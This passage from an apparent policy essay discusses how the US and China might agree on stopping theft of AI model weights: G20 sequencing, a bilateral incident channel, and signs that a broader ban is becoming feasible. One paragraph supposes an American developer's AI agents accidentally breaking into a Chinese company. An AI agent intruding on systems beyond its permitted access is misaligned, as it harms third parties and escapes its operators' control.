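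The G20 endorsed the ban on commercial cyber-espionage only two months after Obama and Xi had agreed to it, but then let the subject drop. The order of events is probably the useful lesson, because the other members had little to argue about once the two largest powers had settled the wording. A Manchester Compact that tried to settle a quarrel between Washington and Beijing would probably end in vague language. Burnham would do well to wait for the bilateral talks to produce a definition of a serious incident, and then ask the G20 to adopt it.

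### Developments that would show agreement is possible

The earliest useful sign would be a published list of the incidents that the US–China channel covers. If the list included the theft of a dangerous model by criminals, weights would be on the agenda for the first time, without either government having to accuse the other. Trump and Xi will have an early opportunity in mid-December 2026, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

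Use of the channel would be stronger evidence than a list. If an American developer's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese company, and both governments later confirmed that a warning had gone through and that China had held back its response, the narrower agreement would have worked in a real incident. If police in one country arrested people for selling weights stolen from the other, that would show that police can cooperate on this as they do on drugs.

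The strongest evidence that a general ban is becoming possible would be a change in what the United States or China offers. An American president could state publicly that US agencies will not copy Chinese developers' unpublished weights. The United States would be giving something up, and Beijing would find the pledge hard to dismiss as a trick. China could revive its 2021 wording on stealing data and apply it to AI developers. Negotiators could also begin to discuss theft together with chip controls or defensive access to models, since a deal that offers China nothing in exchange has little chance. A ban would also become more likely if more Chinese laboratories kept their best weights private, because Beijing would then have more of its own to protect.

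Even the narrow agreement would look doubtful if a government publicly accused another of stealing weights without first trying the channel, or if it tried the channel and got no reply. Statements supporting human control of AI are poor evidence either way, because a government can make them sincerely and still want its rival's weights.
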